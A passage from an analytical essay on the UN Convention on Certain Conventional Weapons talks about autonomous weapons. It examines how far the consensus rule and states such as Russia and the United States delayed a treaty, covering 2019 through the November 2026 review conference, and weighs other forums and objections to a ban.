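Discussion continued after the principles were adopted, though a reader of Moyes's commentary might have feared they would freeze it. By the end of the March 2026 session, over 70 states supported moving to negotiations on the basis of the draft. Campaigners also found the principles useful. Docherty defended the draft's words "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war) partly because they matched earlier CCW documents, including the guiding principles, which the statement misdates to 2024. The wording comes from principle (c) and leaves room for human rights law, which Moyes had found missing from the list.

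But the objection is stronger on legal force. When the GGE recommended that the review conference endorse the 2026 elements, it repeated its 2019 reservation, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Türkiye called the recommendation's qualifiers essential to its agreement and said the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. States had agreed on far more content than in 2019, but some agreed only because it did not bind them.

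In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), Article 36 predicted that the consensus procedure would weaken the draft and that states were unlikely to agree on it. They agreed two years later, though Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

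The principles themselves probably did not delay a treaty. Russia and the United States saw no need for new law and would have been very unlikely to accept a binding text even without them. The principles gave governments that wanted to avoid a treaty something else to support. They also gave other governments agreed wording to build on, and those governments used it in the 2026 text.

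## Did the consensus rule and a few states hold the talks back?

Campaigners blame the slow progress in Geneva on the consensus rule and on the few states that use it to block decisions, mainly Russia and the United States. This explains the outcome of November 2026 well, because a large majority then wanted to negotiate a treaty and Russia refused. It explains the slow progress in 2019 less well, because only thirty states had called for a ban by then.

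### Where the consensus rule comes from

Article 8 of the CCW lets members add a protocol if they adopt it "in the same manner as this Convention", and governments adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980. Members also have to approve rules of procedure for each review conference, and they write the consensus requirement into the GGE's mandates. The 2023 mandate required the group to formulate its text "by consensus" (United Nations, 2025).

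Strictly, consensus means that nobody formally objects, so a government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. Chairs in other forums have occasionally overridden an objection. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, the president declared a deal adopted even though Bolivia objected. In the CCW, one objection is enough to stop a decision. Ray Acheson (2019), in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*, complained that consensus had "come to mean unanimity". Acheson writes for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which belongs to the coalition.

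The consensus rule favours governments that are content with no result. The GGE's mandate runs out on a set date, and if the members can't agree on a new one, the talks stop. States that want a treaty therefore have a reason to accept almost any mandate that keeps the talks going, and their opponents lose little by holding out until the last night.

### Seven days and a missing phrase in 2019

Russia "single-handedly" cut the GGE's 2019 mandate from ten days to seven, according to Acheson, and then refused to join the chair's extra informal consultations. When the formal session resumed on 20 August, the Russian delegation brought a long list of changes, some to wording the group had agreed in earlier years.

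That session was supposed to last two days, but Acheson (2019) reported in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* that it ended at 03:08 the following night. The United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to any mention of "human control" in the final report, although most states supported some version of the idea. They accepted "consideration of the human element" instead. France's objection was odd, since its armed forces minister had said earlier that year that France would not leave life and death to a machine that could "escape any form of human control". In the early hours the American delegation offered to discuss the term at future meetings, but it still considered the concept extremely problematic.

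Acheson's explanation is that these governments are already developing such weapons and want no limits on them. That may be right, but Australia and the United States also argued that the word "control" was ambiguous. Nobody outside those delegations knows which reason mattered more.

The delegates also had to settle the next mandate. The chair's draft gave the GGE fifteen days in each of the next two years to work on "normative and operational frameworks" for autonomous weapons. The chair had kept the phrase vague on purpose, so that states that wanted a ban could take it to mean a treaty and others could take it to mean guidelines. The United States objected because it thought the phrase could only mean a treaty. By the end of the August session, the delegates had not agreed on the number of days, or on whether the group would "develop" aspects of a framework or merely "consider" them.

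In November the annual meeting solved the second problem by using both words. Wareham and Kantack recorded that the GGE was to make recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development" of aspects of the framework. The meeting gave the GGE ten days in 2020 and ten to twenty in 2021.

### Opposing a treaty and blocking a decision

In March 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) told the GGE it was "dismayed that a small group of states have limited the ambition of the majority". According to the campaign's own figures, which Wareham and Kantack gave that October, thirty states wanted a ban and "approximately a dozen" opposed negotiating new law. They named eight of the opponents: Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. By then 93 countries had spoken on the subject, so roughly half were in neither group. The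 campaign did not have a majority for a ban, though according to Acheson many of the remaining countries wanted some kind of new law.

The thirty states were also a mixed group. China supported a ban only on use, and Acheson counted it among the states that tried to weaken the August draft. Egypt and Ghana were on the list, but neither belonged to the CCW, so they could not have helped win a vote there.

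A government can oppose a treaty without obstructing the talks, but the campaign's list of opponents doesn't distinguish between the two. Acheson gives specific examples of obstruction by Russia, and of the United States, France and the United Kingdom keeping "human control" out of the report. Acheson also accuses Australia, Israel and South Korea of watering down the draft, but doesn't say what any of them did. Turkey appears only on the campaign's list, which is evidence that it opposed a treaty but not that it obstructed the talks.

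### The 2021 conference and the 2023 mandate

The pandemic, not the consensus rule, delayed the GGE's first session of 2020 from June to September. The review conference of December 2021 was the first chance in five years to launch negotiations, but it failed to do so. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, named the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* attributed the failure mainly to Russia and the United States, and reported that the coalition condemned the lack of progress.

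The conference got stuck on incendiary weapons as well as autonomous weapons. Ireland proposed informal consultations on incendiary weapons, but an objection blocked the consultations. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), Ireland complained that consensus had given "the power of veto to a small number of states".

The conference gave the GGE two five-day sessions in 2022, according to the United Nations (2022). The members renewed the group again for 2023, and Digital Watch reports that it met that March and May.

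In November 2023 states finally gave the GGE something to draft, the "set of elements of an instrument". The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* describes the mandate as a "carefully crafted formula". The group was to take into account "the example of existing Protocols" but also "other options", so supporters of a treaty and supporters of guidelines could both accept it. The GGE got ten days a year and was to report to the 2026 review conference, preferably finishing before the end of 2025 (United Nations, 2025), but it needed until September 2026.

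Meanwhile, the annual meetings were getting shorter. In 2025 the members agreed to a shortened format and skipped the general debate, and the meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

### Growing support for negotiations

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the coalition's research arm. WILPF reported that the number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the CCW's 128 members.

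Support looks much larger in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and includes many states outside the CCW. In December 2024 it adopted Resolution 79/62, which set up consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee passed a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The Assembly can urge CCW members to negotiate, but only those members can give the GGE a mandate.

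### The review conference of November 2026

Delegates had three main proposals when the conference opened on 16 November. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that seven states wanted a protocol drafted within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the mandate, proposed two years, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States wanted a non-binding document and a five-year mandate.

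| Proposal | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| The conference's decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

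Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. It also disputed the rights of observers, and much of the bargaining took place in private. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority's text then became weaker. By Thursday evening it was full of square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon someone proposed a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed to know what that was. During the night the supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

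At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States in the headline, but the specific objections in the account of the final night are all Russia's. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also single out Russia. The United States openly opposed a binding text, but it did not need to cast a veto while Russia was refusing. Outsiders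 cannot tell whether it would have done so.

The final document confirms the compromise that 日本時事新聞 reports. The GGE must draft an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature", and the word "negotiate" does not appear. In its 2028 report, the group will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. This goes beyond the 2023 mandate because the group will now write the instrument itself, not just a list of elements. The members failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure and could not formally review how the treaty was working. The document does not name the countries that objected.

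Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass was either half full or half empty, according to ABC News. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on autonomous weapons, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

### How far the rule explains the delay

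If the CCW had voted in November 2026, negotiations would probably have begun. The 98 supporters would have made up about three-quarters of the membership, if nearly all of them were members. A vote on a ban in 2019 would almost certainly have failed. That year, Russia and its allies deprived the majority only of three days of meetings and the words "human control".

The rule also doesn't prevent agreement by itself. Members adopted the ban on blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, and a protocol on explosives left behind after a war in 2003. No major power was determined to stop either one. Despite the 2003 protocol, Paul Hannon, who represented Mines Action Canada at the 2019 meeting, wrote in a comment on Løvold's article that the CCW had "achieved nothing of substance since 1995".

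Campaigners have benefited from the veto too. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China supported a CCW protocol that would have allowed armies to keep using many cluster munitions. The proposal failed because around fifty states, most of them members of the treaty that bans these weapons, rejected it.

Some of the delay came from real disagreement about what the rules on these weapons should say. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC, which wants a treaty, told the 2026 conference that the GGE had failed to agree on what to prohibit and restrict and had mostly confirmed general principles of the law of war. According to ThePrint, the group's chair, In den Bosch, had said in March that even non-binding elements were hard to agree on. Voting would end such arguments sooner, but the losing side might stay out of the treaty.

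Acheson also complained that chairs take military powers more seriously than other states. When Russia wanted changes to every paragraph in August 2019, the organisers put the text on a screen and tracked each change. Ireland and South Africa asked why a passage on biased algorithms had disappeared, although nobody had objected to it, and got no real answer. A different voting rule would not necessarily end this habit, but it would give chairs less reason to indulge a single delegation.

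### The case for another forum

Many campaigners want to move the negotiations out of the Geneva forum. Human Rights Watch (2022) used the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear weapon treaties as models. States negotiated the first two in independent processes outside the UN, and the General Assembly started the process for the third. All three began with frustration at a forum that worked by consensus. Human Rights Watch attributes their success partly to the participants' common purpose and to decisions by vote.

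These processes were fast. In October 1996, a few months after the CCW had adopted weaker rules on mines, Canada invited governments to conclude a landmine treaty, and they signed it fourteen months later. Norway began the cluster munition process in February 2007, after a CCW review conference had declined to negotiate a ban, and states adopted a treaty in May 2008.

One obvious objection is that such a treaty would mostly bind countries that don't build the weapons. Japan made a similar argument to the UN in 2024. Its government wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and considered it essential that states with advanced technology take part. As 日本時事新聞 points out, a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but not these neighbours.

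But staying in the CCW would not solve this problem. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, and by May 2026 only 111 had accepted the one on blinding lasers. Russia could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and then never join. The consensus rule gives the military powers a say over the text without obliging them to follow it. The CCW does make it more likely that they will, because governments more readily accept rules they helped to write.

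Recent events have weakened the landmine model. Several European countries have left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. The stigma that campaigners count on may restrain states outside the treaty in peacetime, but these governments decided it was poor protection against a neighbour with mines. Swissinfo was more hopeful before the November conference, arguing that opening talks on autonomous weapons would show that states could still agree on limits.

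The General Assembly is a possible middle course, since every UN member can take part and no state has a veto. But in October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations inside the CCW. Their votes are not a mandate to move to the Assembly, and some of those states might not follow the campaigners there.

### Objections to a ban

Some critics think the failure to agree on a ban is no great loss. According to the headline of Kahn's article on the 2021 conference, it "might be a good thing". The United States argued in its paper for the 2026 conference that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding document because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

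The point about ratification is fair, since a treaty can take years to enter into force. But the American timetable was also slow, with a first version due only at the end of 2029. A government can also abandon a non-binding document without the notice that a treaty normally requires.

Supporters of a treaty answer the argument about civilians by saying they don't want to ban every autonomous weapon. The ICRC has proposed banning those that are unpredictable and those that target people, but an army could still use an autonomous system to shoot down incoming missiles.

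This answer is weaker for an army whose enemy jams its radio links, because that army's drones are useless at the front unless they can finish an attack on their own. The ICRC's rules would let such a drone attack a column of tanks in open country, but not the infantry walking beside them. A government that expects to be invaded may well refuse that restriction, even if it has no objection to the ICRC's other rules.
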